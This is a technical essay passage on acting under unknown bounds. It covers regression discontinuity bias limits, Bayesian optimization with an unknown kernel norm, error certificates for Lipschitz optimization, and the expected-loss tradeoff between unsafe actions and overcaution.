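Econometricians face a similar problem in regression discontinuity studies. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose severity score is above a cutoff. Patients just above and just below it are similar, so a jump in recovery rates at the cutoff suggests the treatment works. If few patients are very close to the cutoff, the researcher must extrapolate from patients farther away, which requires a limit B on how sharply the recovery curve can bend.

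Suppose the researcher has patients at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 on each side. Extending a straight line through the two averages to the cutoff can be wrong by up to 0.1² · B on each side, or 0.02 · B in total. If the estimated effect is 0.10 and the margin for sampling error is 0.04, the full range is 0.10 ± (0.04 + 0.02 · B).

| Limit on the second derivative, B | Range for the treatment effect |
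|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 4 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| 8 | −0.10 to 0.30 |

The conclusion that the treatment helps holds for every B below the break-even value of 3. More patients at the same scores would shrink the 0.04 term but not the 0.02 · B term.

Imbens and Wager (2017), in *Optimized Regression Discontinuity Designs*, compute the estimate that minimizes the sum of the sampling variance and the squared worst-case bias for a given B. They defend the need for B on the grounds that all practical methods in this field require estimates of related quantities for tuning. With an explicit B, readers can at least see what the result depends on.

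Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Optimal Inference in a Class of Regression Models*, show why one can't simply choose the bound from the data. In line with Low's theorem, they prove that tuning a confidence interval to the data can't make it much shorter if it must remain valid for every function the assumptions allow. They therefore favor showing how the results change over a range of bounds, so that readers can find the result for the bound they consider right.

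The numerical bound has to come with the exact assumption behind it. Imbens and Wager note that Armstrong and Kolesár's condition allows jumps away from the cutoff that their own rules out. With the same bound, Imbens and Wager's intervals can be substantially shorter.

This practice suits a safety review, where people can argue over the table before anyone acts. An agent in operation can't leave the choice to readers, so someone has to decide in advance which bounds must permit an action, preferably before seeing which ones do.

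### Enlarging the assumed norm over time

An optimizer can start with a guess at the constant and relax it. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) considers a program that searches for the maximum of an unknown function when the function's kernel norm and the right length scales are also unknown. The program always tests the input where the upper edge of its error band is highest. If the assumed norm is too small, the band can miss the true maximum, and the program may never test there.

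In one example, the function is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. Measurements from the straight part make long length scales look likely, even though the prior favors short ones, and the resulting confidence band excludes the bump. One remedy is to raise the assumed norm and shorten the length scales as the search goes on, so that the set of functions under consideration keeps growing and eventually includes the true one.

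Regret has a different meaning here. It is the gap in each round between the maximum and the value the program obtained, and the aim is for the average gap to approach zero. Early mistakes hardly matter over a long run. Suppose the assumed norm in round t is the fourth root of t and the true norm is 10. The assumed norm is too low until round 10,000. If the gap never exceeds 1, those early rounds add at most 0.001 to the average over ten million rounds. The assumed norm also has to grow slowly, because a larger norm widens the band and makes the program explore more.

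This reasoning fails for safety, since one of those first 10,000 tests may cause the accident. Enlarging the norm also has the opposite effect in a safe search, making the agent more cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues' schedule would therefore start a safe search with its most permissive assumption, when it has the least data. Starting with a very large norm and lowering it would be safer, but data can't justify lowering it without a second-order assumption.

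### Finding a good option and certifying it

A search can find a function's maximum with far fewer evaluations than it takes to prove that it has. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, give the extreme example of a constant function. One evaluation finds the maximum, because every point is a maximum. Certifying that no other point exceeds it by more than ε takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, where d is the number of inputs, because the function could rise in any region left unsampled. With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 200 evaluations for one input and 64 trillion for six.

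For other functions, they prove that the number of evaluations needed for a certificate is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

Points where the function is far below its maximum add little to this integral, since a few samples can rule out a large region around them. On the interval from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, the integral is 100 for a constant function but about 4.6 for f(x) = 1 − x.

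One motivating example is a nuclear engineering calculation in which a higher output means a greater hazard, and a certificate would limit the worst case. A designer would hope that the hazard is equally low everywhere, but the function is then flat, and certifying it requires the most function evaluations.

The certificate also requires a known L. Suppose a user evaluates a flat function at the centers of 100 equal cells, so that no point is more than 0.005 from a sample. With L = 2, the true maximum is at most 0.01 above the best value found. If L is really 20, it could be as much as 0.1 above. Underestimating L therefore invalidates the bound on the rest of the function but doesn't change the quality of the best point found.

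A designer therefore needs the certificate only to decide which settings are safe. Once those are known, an uncertified search is adequate for choosing the best of them, because a mistake at that stage only reduces performance.

### The cost of error on each side

In Tokmak and colleagues' comparison with SafeOpt, assuming too small a norm led to unsafe tests, and assuming too large a norm made the search too slow. The first error may injure someone, while the second usually wastes an opportunity. But overcaution can also hurt people, for example if it prevents the search from finding a better setting for a medical device. It may also reduce safety indirectly if users find the cautious band impractical and replace it with a fixed one that has no guarantee.

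A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from accepting a safe action, C the loss from accepting an unsafe one, and p the probability that the action is unsafe. Accepting it is better than declining, on average, if

p < G / (G + C).

p can be as high as one third if the loss is twice the gain, but it has to be below about 0.1 percent if the loss is 1,000 times the gain. If the agent will make many such decisions and an accident is irreversible, p has to be lower still, because the risks add up.

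Unlike an estimate of L, a track record of earlier decisions can supply p, provided those decisions used the same method on comparable systems. By the calculation behind the rule of three, eight such decisions without an unsafe outcome are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that p is below one third, and about 3,000 are needed to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

### When an uncertified estimate is good enough

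Acting on an uncertified estimate is most reasonable when something other than the estimate limits the harm. A drone that tests new settings inside a net can crash without hurting anyone, and a reliable cut-off switch can stop a heater before the tank bursts. An estimate that is too low then leads to a repair or an interrupted run, and the failed test raises the estimate for next time.

Without such a limit, the designer needs a large margin and a reason to believe that the samples could have revealed the hazard. An estimate of 1.9 is weak support for an action with a break-even constant of 2, but better support for one with a break-even constant of 10. Even the larger margin does not protect against a dip that fits between the samples, so a known mechanism that makes narrow dips implausible helps more than a larger safety factor. If the system also shows warning signs before it fails, as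 a slowly heating tank does, the agent can move in small steps and retreat in time.

The decision also depends on how risky the alternative is. Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain at no risk, but a car can't safely stop in the middle of a highway, and a doctor who withholds an uncertain treatment leaves the patient with the disease. If the untreated disease kills 30 percent of patients and the best available estimate of the treatment's risk is 10 percent, insisting on a certificate would probably lead to more deaths, because treatment would still be safer even if its true risk were twice the estimate.
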